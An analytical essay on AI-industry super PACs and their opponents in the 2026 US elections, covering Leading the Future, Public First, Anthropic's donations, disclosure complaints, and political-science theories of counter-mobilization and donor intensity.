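Leading the Future's two leaders come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt is a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto has worked for prominent Democrats. Vlasto also used to advise Fairshake, according to Wikiwand's *Leading the Future*, which cites NBC News.

The lead super PAC raises the money and passes most of it on. By the end of June 2026 it had given $20 million to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and $20 million to American Mission, which works in Republican ones. They correspond to the crypto industry's Protect Progress and Defend American Jobs. The network has also moved into state politics. In the first quarter of 2026 it sent $3 million to a Florida committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

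The division makes the connection between the groups less visible to voters. Federal law requires an ad to name the committee that paid for it, but a Democrat who sees "Think Big" at the end of an ad has no obvious reason to connect it with a group that helps elect Trump supporters. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found the same donors funding opposite messages. Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

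Build American AI, a nonprofit, can run political ads while disclosing less about its funding than the super PACs must. NOTUS explained that a nonprofit's ad can name a candidate and criticize her record on AI. As long as the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group need only tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total. NOTUS also reported that Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, but the super PAC's filing shows only $11 million in total outlays, and $10 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission. If Build American AI received the $5 million, it probably came from somewhere else, and the public can't see where.

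Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the nonprofit also paid social media influencers. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, summarized the report in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). According to the release, the nonprofit's vendors had sought out "left-of-center" influencers on TikTok and Instagram, and the resulting ads did not disclose who had paid for them.

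### Choosing candidates

Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in independent expenditures by the network across 50 races. Half of it supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining 22%, about $8.2 million, opposed Alex Bores, and the network spent nothing against any Republican. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Think Big's campaign against Bores began with $118,350.

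The next largest sum, $5.2 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Excluding those two races, the average was about $500,000, which is a lot in a low-turnout House primary but very little in a Senate race.

Like Fairshake, the network prefers candidates who are likely to win. In Georgia it spent $1.1 million on two Republicans running for safe House seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*, and both won their primaries. It was even more cautious in west Texas, where American Mission stayed out of the first round of a Republican primary around Lubbock. Tom Sell took 40% of the vote in that round, more than double any rival's share, and American Mission then spent $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff.

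Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits", meaning people who already agree with the donors, rather than to change anyone's mind. The Texas races fit that description, since several of the candidates American Mission supported had already called for investment in AI or fewer AI regulations on their websites. But the industry's help in an election may also make a legislator who agrees with it more reluctant to change her mind later, and we can't detect that effect by counting how many of its candidates won.

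### The Gober ad

American Mission's commercial for Gober, for example, did not use the words "artificial intelligence". Gober, an Austin lawyer and formerly the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, was running for the House seat of Michael McCaul, a retiring Republican. The ad called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". It came closest to AI when it mentioned his support for investment in Texas technology to "defeat China".

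The Tribune reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing the ad and about $747,000 in total on Gober through late February. A commercial for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, came only slightly closer to the subject, promising that she would "promote and advance American innovation", along with supporting the police and making life more affordable.

Leaving AI out of the ads makes sense if the aim is to win. Republican primary voters care a good deal about loyalty to Trump and much less about which level of government regulates AI developers, and many who do think about AI distrust it. An ad promising lighter rules might have hurt Gober. Koltai found that Public First's super PACs also left AI out of ads for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas.

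Kendall and Carey picture a democracy in which people who care intensely about a policy make their case to citizens who don't, and those citizens decide. The Gober ad made no case about AI. It could win a voter over without her learning that its donors wanted federal law to override state AI laws. She could look up Gober's views on his website and the donors in the FEC's records, but few people do that before a primary. Gober could easily find out who had helped him and what they wanted.

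The early ad against Bores did argue about AI rules, warning of a "chaotic patchwork", so the network doesn't always avoid the subject. But it usually does, which weakens any claim that its victories show support for its policies.

### Other industry groups

Meta has concentrated on the states, where legislators have written most of the country's AI laws. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices, including seats in the legislature, according to the Tribune. Meta has a direct interest in Texas because it owns data centers there, and the leaders of both chambers have made data center development a priority for the 2027 session.

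Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit backed by David Sacks. Axios reported in April 2026 that it planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose. The crypto industry had already used a similar system through Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase launched, which gives politicians letter grades. Innovation Council Action's scorecard ties AI policy more closely to one president, which makes the group less useful for winning over Democrats.

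Building the Future, a late addition to Leading the Future's network, supports candidates who favor data centers and began running ads in mid-October 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that it spent $2.51 million, all on Graham in South Carolina, and had reported no donations through September 30. Voters there therefore saw its ads before they could find out who had paid for them.

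### The complaint about hidden payments

On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that seeks stricter campaign finance rules, filed a complaint with the FEC against the super PACs Think Big and American Mission. Super PACs must report whom they pay, and the center alleges that these two used shell companies to conceal the recipients.

Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its disbursements, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission reported paying 94.4%, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the ads began, and appear to exist only on paper. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that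 both are Delaware companies that give mail centers as their official addresses.

A large payment to one company proves little by itself. Super PACs often hire a single firm to make their ads and buy airtime, and airtime is most of the cost. The complaint therefore depends on its claim that neither company is a "bona fide commercial vendor operating at arm’s length" (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The super PACs should have named the firms that did the work if the companies simply passed the money on. The matching formation dates and the mail-center addresses make that plausible but don't prove it.

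The center guesses at two motives. Consultants may not want the public to know that they work for opponents of AI regulation, and those who serve one party may fear losing clients if they also work with the other. By late October, Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

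### Where the copy differs from the original

Leading the Future copied nearly all of Fairshake's method, but with less money and in less favorable conditions. Its super PACs have raised less than a third of the $245 million that CNBC counted for crypto in 2024. They have also stayed away from close general elections. Sledge found that only 5% of the direct spending by the two main AI networks went to contested general election races, while Fairshake spent about $40 million in Ohio alone.

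Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centers and AI. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in late October, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the caution. But the unspent money doesn't prove a retreat, because Fairshake also kept a large reserve after 2024 and announced it as a fund for the next election.

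Accepting the network's support has become a political risk too, at least for Democrats. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the website of a campaign against Leading the Future, lists more than 50 organizations asking politicians to pledge to refuse the network's help. Although the pledge can't stop the ads, it can hurt the candidates they are meant to help by giving opponents a reason to talk about who paid for them.

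A larger difference is that Leading the Future has an opponent with money. Brown had plenty of Democratic money behind him in Ohio, but nobody had raised a national fund to protect politicians who were skeptical of crypto, whereas Bores had the support of Public First. By Sledge's count, the two AI networks together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that and Public First spent the other $13 million or so, so Leading the Future was outspent in the one race where it set out to punish someone. Bores still lost, but a legislator who offends the AI industry can now hope for more help than a critic of crypto could have expected in 2024.

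Unlike the crypto industry, the AI industry is also divided over regulation. Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz all stood to gain from lighter treatment of crypto. Anthropic, however, funds the side opposing Leading the Future. It had given Public First's nonprofit $40 million by November 2026, according to Koltai, though Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups both camps' donors as "Big AI" and counts more than $180 million from them. That is reasonable in a report about how few people pay for elections, but the total combines donations to opposing sides.

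Companies are also divided internally. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. In July 2026, some OpenAI staff promised to put together more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that favors stronger AI rules, according to Stan. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future, but the Guardrails Alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led Brockman to stop giving.

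## Which side mobilized first?

Each camp says it is spending in response to the other. Safety advocates were the first to fund research and promote state laws on advanced AI, while AI industry investors and executives were the first to build a large election fund. The order matters because the group that started the contest can't excuse its spending as only matching its opponent's.

| Date | Event |
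|---|---|
| February 2024 | State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in California |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the first version of the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53, a narrower California bill, and Newsom signs it |
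| November 2025 | Leading the Future names Alex Bores as its first target, and Public First launches |
| February 2026 | Anthropic gives $20 million to Public First Action |
| June 2026 | Public First Action says it has raised more than $80 million |
| July 2026 | Anthropic gives another $20 million |

### State bills before super PACs

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, and allowed California's attorney general to sue over catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned with extinction risk, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then tentatively supported the amended bill in a letter to Newsom. Newsom vetoed it over concerns that it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according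 to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

In that fight, safety advocates wanted a new law and most of the industry wanted to keep things as they were. Neither side had an AI super PAC, but the industry began spending heavily on politics well before Leading the Future existed. Campaign Legal Center dates that spending from late 2024, when AI companies and executives turned their attention to the incoming Trump administration.

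The roles were reversed in Washington in 2025. The industry's allies wanted a new law, a ten-year moratorium on state rules, while safety advocates and state officials wanted to keep things as they were. The Senate rejected the moratorium on July 1, and Leading the Future registered as a super PAC six weeks later.

The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said they were responding to a "vast force" that wanted to slow down AI and create a patchwork of regulation, and called their network "the counterforce", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. One of its stated goals was to counter "doomer" voices in the technology world. No rival AI super PAC of any size existed at the time, so the "vast force" must have been the advocates, researchers and legislators working for AI laws, and the donors behind them.

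### Did Anthropic provoke the industry's network?

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, blames Anthropic. He told Rogelberg that the industry's investors created Leading the Future in direct response to Anthropic's growing part in AI legislation. He doubted that any of this would have happened without the company's efforts to advance those laws.

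The rivalry is older than the super PACs. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety and cofounded Anthropic, while Greg Brockman stayed and later became one of Leading the Future's largest donors. By August 2025, Anthropic had also shown that it would break with the rest of the industry, through its letter on SB 1047 and Dario Amodei's public arguments against the moratorium.

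But the dates don't support giving Anthropic so large a role. The company gave its clearest endorsement of a state law, SB 53, about two weeks after Leading the Future launched, so that endorsement can't have prompted the launch. Before then, it had given late and qualified support to a bill that failed. Wiener and Bores wrote the bills that alarmed the industry, and advocacy groups campaigned for those bills, whether or not Anthropic helped.

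Kovacevich is probably right that Leading the Future was a response to state lawmaking. Two other events help explain its timing. Congress had just refused to stop the states from regulating AI, and Fairshake had shown a few months earlier what an industry could do with a large election fund.

### Public First and the "gap"

Brad Carson, a Democrat who represented Oklahoma in the House, and Chris Stewart, a Republican who represented Utah, announced Public First in late November 2025. Their network has the same structure as the one it opposes, with a lead super PAC, also called Public First, and an affiliate for each party. Citation Needed lists Carson as the leader of the Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart as the leader of the Republican one, Defending Our Values. A nonprofit, Public First Action, sits above all three.

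Nobody disputes that this network was a reaction. A news summary carried by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said at the time that the founders wanted to counter the industry's $100 million, and Sledge describes the purpose the same way. The launch came soon after Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) reported on November 17. But the attack on Bores probably didn't start the planning. According to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark had said in September that his company was working on a super PAC strategy.

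Public First's founders also had aims beyond countering Leading the Future. In the launch statement, quoted in danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Carson spoke of risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity".

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation in February 2026, it wrote that there were "few organized efforts" to mobilize people who understood what was at stake, while "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. It said Public First Action was "working to fill that gap". This was a fair description of election money, since Leading the Future claimed $125 million at that point and Carson claimed nearly $50 million, apparently including Anthropic's $20 million. It was much less accurate about advocacy in general, because safety donors had by then been paying for research, training and policy work for about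 a decade.

Anthropic gave a different reason in July, when it announced the second $20 million without mentioning the other side's money (Anthropic, 2026). It pointed to the growing power of AI models, including its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. It now called transparency rules insufficient and wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that could cause catastrophes. It also said it was trying to "raise the salience" of the policy debate. These goals give Anthropic reasons to spend whether or not anyone is spending against it.

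### What Anthropic's money may pay for

Anthropic's two donations can pay for public education and policy work. Anthropic wrote in its July announcement that neither may be used to influence a federal, state or local candidate's election.

The February announcement did not mention a restriction, and many journalists assumed that the money would go to campaigns, as Bloomberg Government did in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected this in April. Transformer had asked whether the gift complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions, and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections. Transformer noted that the earlier silence had probably helped Public First by making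 it appear to have more money for elections than it did.

Education and electioneering are hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran ads in New Jersey saying that the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. The tax authorities may not treat the ads as political activity, since they didn't tell anyone how to vote. Transformer does not say whose money paid for them.

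Restricted money can also make room for election spending by other donors. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4) nonprofit's election work as requiring it to stay below half of the group's spending. On that reading, a nonprofit that spends $60 million can put just under $30 million into elections. If another donor adds $20 million for education alone, total spending rises to $80 million and the election limit to just under $40 million. The group can then legally spend almost $10 million more of its other donors' money on campaigns, even though none of the new donor's money goes to them. Transformer warned that Public First Action might have to stay far below half, which would make the effect smaller.

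In April, Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). In May, Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

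### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Anthropic is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action. The nonprofit said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. The other $60 million or more came from donors the group has not identified. Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but he didn't say how much they gave.

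Some of this money has reached elections. By April the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, according to an analysis of FEC filings in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It sent nearly $10 million more to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios. If the group has respected Anthropic's restriction, unnamed donors supplied the entire sum of about $15 million.

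According to the available figures, Anthropic had supplied a quarter of the network's reported total through June and, as a company, none of the money for elections. For that period, the figures don't support Citation Needed's claim that Anthropic is the network's main funder. Anthropic's staff, however, supplied much of the $3.4 million that the Public First super PAC raised in the second quarter.

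Transformer found the secrecy awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Transformer the arrangement was "pretty standard". Cohen had given $500,000 to the network's super PACs, more than any other named individual at that point. He said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending and that Leading the Future had motivated him in particular. Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but its nonprofit does not.

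### Smaller groups that want stronger rules

Chris Larsen, the cofounder of Ripple, gave nearly all the money received by You Can Push Back, a super PAC that supported Bores. Its FEC filing for May 2026 shows that he had given $3,514,411.93 of the $3,515,911.93 it had received. The other $1,500 came from a law firm. Larsen gave $3 million on April 10 and $500,000 on April 21, according to Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen*. Ripple helped fund Fairshake, and Larsen has now used a super PAC against the network that copied Fairshake's method.

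The Guardrails Alliance, run by progressive organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, relies on tech workers and labor unions. One of its leaders says it has no large corporate donors. Blavity reported that it had raised about $5 million and was spending $250,000 to help Bores. Its super PAC had less than $400,000 on hand at the end of June, so pledges or an affiliated group may account for much of the $5 million. Thomas says the alliance is fighting an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. Public First couldn't adopt that aim because it spends money on Republicans.

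The Alliance for a Better Future, which launched in March 2026, is pushing for tougher AI rules, though its "pro-innovation" label and conservative members, including the Heritage Foundation, could make it look like an ally of Leading the Future. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused tech companies of seeking "legal amnesty" while eliminating state protections. The Daily Signal also described the group as an opponent of Leading the Future and said it would fight for child-safety rules in state and national legislation.

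Alliance for Better Future belongs in the safeguards camp based on its positions on rules and preemption, but most of its members are not safety advocates in the sense of fearing severe harm from advanced AI. The alliance's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) opens with parents of children harmed by chatbots. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising in 2026, and coverage of its launch didn't identify its funders.

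Other groups organized without much money. In April 2026 a coalition of parents, environmentalists, AI safety groups and watchdogs asked members of Congress to disavow support from AI super PACs, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026).

### Truman and disturbed interests

Political scientists have long expected organizing on one side to produce organizing on the other. In *The Governmental Process* (1951), David Truman argued that groups form when a change, such as a new technology, war or law, disturbs people's established relations. The people it hurts organize to restore their position. Their success may disturb others, who organize in turn, so groups appear in waves.

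The AI groups did appear in waves. State bills threatened developers, and some of the developers' investors and executives built Leading the Future, which then threatened the advocates and legislators behind the bills. Cohen's reason for giving is what Truman would expect, and so is the $20 million that Public First Action said it raised in ten days. Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's election spending, though as fundraisers they have an obvious motive to say so.

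Truman's account is less helpful in explaining who organizes. AI has disturbed many more people than the donors to these networks, including workers who fear for their jobs and parents who fear for their children. These workers and parents organized later and with far less money. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why. In a large group, each member benefits from the others' efforts and is tempted to leave the work to them. But a few people with very large stakes can find it worthwhile to pay for everything themselves. Four people paid for nearly all of Leading the Future's super PACs, and one man paid for nearly all of You Can Push Back.

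Truman's theory also can't identify an aggressor, because every group can point to an earlier disturbance. Leading the Future can point to SB 1047, and the advocates can point to the technology itself.

### Austen-Smith and Wright on counteractive lobbying

David Austen-Smith and John Wright made a more exact prediction in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994), which asks why groups lobby legislators who already agree with them. In their model, lobbyists supply information to a legislator who is unsure how to vote. A group has little reason to pay for lobbying a friendly legislator until the other side starts lobbying her.

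Suppose a legislator is 70% likely to vote your way. Winning her vote is worth 10 to you, and lobbying costs 1. If nobody lobbies against you, your own lobbying might raise the chance to 75%, which is worth only 0.5, so you don't lobby. Suppose instead that your opponents lobby her and the chance falls to 40%. If you could bring it back to 65%, that would be worth 2.5, so you lobby. You have spent 1 and are still worse off than if neither side had lobbied.

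Austen-Smith and Wright tested the model on the Senate's 1987 vote on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. They found that groups lobbied friendly senators largely to counteract lobbying by their opponents. Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech replied in 1996 that this evidence was ambiguous, and the debate wasn't settled.

The model predicts that the side that dislikes the likely outcome will mobilize first, and both of the early AI fights fit this prediction. In California, where there was no law, safety advocates mobilized first and the industry responded. States were free to legislate when supporters of the moratorium began pushing for it in Congress, and its opponents then responded.

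The model fits the 2026 elections only in part. Public First spent $13 million supporting Bores, nearly two-thirds of its total spending by the end of June, and he was the one candidate Leading the Future was trying to defeat. But Public First had also backed candidates in ten other races, and Kovacevich said the two sides had fought each other only in the Manhattan primary. In most races, then, Public First was helping friendly candidates whom the other side was not attacking. The model also concerns information given to legislators, whereas much of the super PACs' money paid for advertising to voters.

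### Meyer and Staggenborg on countermovements

David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg studied opposing social movements, such as those for and against legal abortion, in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996). They proposed that a countermovement is likely to appear under three conditions:

1. The original movement shows signs of success.
2. Its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population.
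3. The people it threatens can find political allies.

All three conditions held in August 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, and the U.S. Senate had refused to override state laws. Investors had large sums at stake, and the Trump administration was on their side. The first condition helps explain why Leading the Future didn't appear in 2024, when Newsom's veto had given the industry what it wanted.

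Meyer and Staggenborg also expected a side that loses in one arena to try another, and opponents to borrow each other's tactics. After the Senate vote, the campaign for preemption continued in Congress and expanded to a presidential order and elections. Public First then copied Leading the Future's structure almost exactly.

Of the three theories, this one best explains the timing. Its weakness is that Leading the Future isn't a social movement, which would have to recruit supporters. The network has so few donors that they can start or stop it when they choose, and it lost an expected gift when Brockman changed his mind.

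### Who can plead self-defense?

Safety advocates didn't bring super PACs into AI policy, but that excuses only a response about as large as the attack. Public First spent much more than Leading the Future in Manhattan, and it also spent in races where Leading the Future was absent and there was no attack to answer.

The industry's investors can truthfully say that safety advocates sought new laws first. But the "vast force" the investors complained of had mostly used research, lobbying and ordinary legislation. It is normal for citizens and legislators to propose laws that an industry dislikes, and the industry had already defeated one, SB 1047, without an election fund.

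Each camp says it is defending itself against the other, but the Manhattan voters who saw more than $20 million of advertising about Bores had attacked neither camp.

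## Does super PAC money show how much anyone cares?

Politicians can give weight to an intense minority only if they can tell that it is intense. In Seth Hill's model they can, because some people take actions that nobody with a mild preference would bother to take, such as spending weekends phoning legislators. Giving $25 million to a super PAC is a much larger action, but whether it is better evidence of intensity depends on how much the donor sacrifices and what she expects in return.

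Hill also assumes that costly actions have no effect on who wins the election, so the only reason to take one is to show the candidates how much you care. But a super PAC spends its money on advertising, which can change votes even if no politician learns anything from the donation. Someone may therefore give to influence the result, without caring whether politicians learn how strongly she feels.

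### Hypothetical example 1: a donor worth $2 billion

A donor worth $2 billion who gives $25 million to a super PAC gives up 1.25% of her wealth. Someone with $50,000 would give up the same share by donating $625. If the share of wealth measures the sacrifice, the two donors have shown that they care equally, but the first gift pays for 40,000 times as much advertising.

The comparison probably overstates the billionaire's sacrifice. The sacrifices are equal only if losing 1% of your wealth hurts the same however much you have, an assumption economists often make for convenience. The person with $50,000 may have most of it in a car and a retirement account, and $625 could be a month's groceries. The billionaire still has $1.975 billion and can probably buy almost anything she could before.

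The size of a gift depends on both the donor's wealth and the share of it she is willing to give up. A donor worth $2 billion and a donor worth $50 million could each give $25 million. The gifts would look the same in an FEC filing, although the second donor gave up half her wealth, forty times the share the first gave up.

### Hypothetical example 2: a firm with $10 billion at stake

Suppose a firm would earn an extra $10 billion under a favorable government rule, and that spending $25 million on elections would raise the chance of that rule by half a percentage point. The expected gain is 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, which leaves the firm $25 million ahead on average. The spending is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

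The firm's gift is an investment, like building a factory, because the firm expects to get back more than it spends. That makes it different from the sacrifice a volunteer makes by giving up a weekend. The gift does show that the firm has a lot at stake, since a competitor with $1 billion at stake would expect to get back only $5 million from the same spending and wouldn't give.

This is commercial intensity, meaning strong political effort from large financial stakes in a policy. It is real intensity, since Hill's model doesn't require a preference to be unselfish, and a law that ruins a company also hurts the people who work there. But the size of the firm's gift depends on its expected return, and a firm whose managers have no opinion about AI policy beyond its effect on profits could give the same amount.

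Some evidence suggests that real companies give this way. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) found that crypto, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies had spent $294 million to influence the 2026 federal elections by June, or 57% of the $517 million that all corporations had reported. Governments are deciding how to regulate all four industries. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' gifts to Donald Trump's incoming administration brought clear "returns" in influence over policy, and that the industry then turned to Congress. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors limits on political money, lists super PAC donors with business before the government, including Jeffrey Yass, who gave $16 million and whose company is invested in TikTok, a long-standing subject of legislation. None of this proves an exchange of money for policy, since these donors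 may also have ordinary political views.

A well-known objection to the investment account is that if $25 million really bought an expected $50 million, companies should spend far more on politics than they do. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder made this argument in 2003 and concluded that most political giving is closer to consumption, something people do because they enjoy taking part. They wrote before super PACs existed, when small and medium gifts from individuals supplied most campaign money. Their argument is less convincing for a network that gets 99% of its super PAC money from four people.

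The size of a donation depends on both how much the donor has at stake and how much money the donor has. A wealthy donor with a moderate stake can give as much as a donor with an enormous stake and little money. A large donation is also no evidence of how many people share the donor's view, because a single person or firm can make it.

### Why a few companies organize and millions of citizens don't

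The missing number matters more because large groups have a harder time raising money than small ones, for reasons Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action*. His argument concerns collective goods, which benefit every member of a group whether or not she helped pay for them. A federal law that overrides state AI rules is a collective good for AI developers, because it would apply equally to those that gave nothing to Leading the Future.

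A member of the group will pay the whole cost if her share of the gain is worth more. Olson wrote the condition as F > C/V, where F is her fraction of the group's gain, C is the cost and V is the group's total gain. Suppose a $25 million campaign would bring the AI industry an expected $100 million. C/V is then one quarter, so any company that would receive more than a quarter of the gain should be willing to pay for the whole campaign. If the industry consisted of twenty equal companies, each would receive 5% and none would pay for it alone.

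Groups with a few very large members are therefore the most likely to act. They also share the cost unevenly, which Olson called a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small." Once the largest members have paid, the smaller ones already have more of the benefit than they would have bought for themselves. Perplexity gave Leading the Future $100,000, or 0.4% of what the Brockmans gave. Perplexity may care less, or it may have given less only because others had already paid.

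Suppose that, in the second example, the rule that brings the firm $10 billion would also cost each of 200 million adults $100. Their combined loss is $20 billion, twice what the firm gains. If one of them gives $50 to the opposing side and each of her dollars has as much effect as each of the firm's, she changes the odds by one in 100 million. That is worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent to her, so she keeps the $50. If everyone reasons the same way, the FEC's records will show $25 million on one side and nothing on the other.

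An article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied Olson's point to campaign finance, noting that small contributors are hard to organize even when they fully agree. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same reasoning to technology companies, which have a very large stake in any law governing their industry, while each voter has only a small one. It describes Big Tech firms as "ideally situated" to obtain laws that benefit them.

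Olson argued that an industry is strongest on narrow questions specific to it, where it is usually the only organized group, and much weaker on questions that divide the whole country. The AI industry's advantage should therefore shrink as AI becomes more of a national issue. Olson probably exaggerated how selfish people are, since later laboratory tests of his theory found less free riding than he expected.

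Safety advocates are especially hard to explain with Olson's theory. Most of them would gain no more from AI rules than anyone else, so the theory implies that they would leave the work to others. Olson conceded that his theory offered little insight into philanthropic lobbies, which represent people other than their supporters. But in a footnote on utopian movements, he pointed out that if a benefit is large enough, even a tiny share of it can justify one member's contribution. People who think AI could kill everyone might reason this way about preventing that. Their gifts would then be evidence of how large they believe the danger is, but not that they are right.

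### Wilson's grid

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, doubted that any single theory could explain regulation. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test theories he thought misguided, mainly the theory that industries capture their regulators. His own explanation began with who pays for a policy and who benefits. Paul Quirk, a contributor to the resulting book, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) that Wilson collected information on costs and benefits without telling him why. Political scientists have used the grid widely since:

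| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

In client politics, a small group seeks a favor at everyone else's expense and may get it because nobody else notices. Entrepreneurial politics is harder for the side seeking a law, since the companies that would pay for it have strong reason to fight, while the people it would help have little reason to organize and need someone to act for them. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, gives clean air as a classic case, because each citizen benefits a little while the costs fall heavily on relatively few companies. Congress still passed strong clean air laws in 1970, so a skilled political entrepreneur can sometimes win.

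The RAISE Act looks like entrepreneurial politics. A few large developers bear its costs, any reduction in severe harm would benefit everyone, and Alex Bores acted as the entrepreneur. A federal ban on state AI laws with nothing in return looks like client politics, but its costs are less widely spread than they seem. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected such a ban, partly because state legislators and governors stood to lose power and were already organized.

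AI fits the grid badly in other ways too. Peter Schuck, a law professor, objected that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits of a policy will fall, a problem that DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, called crucial. It is especially serious for AI because the two camps disagree about who would bear the costs and who would benefit, so they can put the same law in different boxes. Safety advocates say that stronger rules protect everyone at the expense of a few companies. The light-regulation camp says that such rules impose costs on everyone, through slower progress and lost ground to China. If the rules would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors, as its opponents suspect, they would be client politics with Anthropic as the client.

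Other small groups besides the AI industry also have a lot to lose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, health care and education. Those groups have their own lobbies and may want rules that protect their incomes. A fight between them and AI developers would be interest-group politics, and perhaps neither side would represent the public.

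Finally, Wilson's "many" usually have little at stake individually, as with a tariff that adds a few cents to the price of sugar. They would have much more at stake in a catastrophe that killed them, but each person would still have almost no chance of preventing it by giving $50.

### The same test for both camps

The gifts that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans made to Leading the Future are what we would expect from people making an investment, but also from very rich people who care about AI policy, whether moderately or a great deal.

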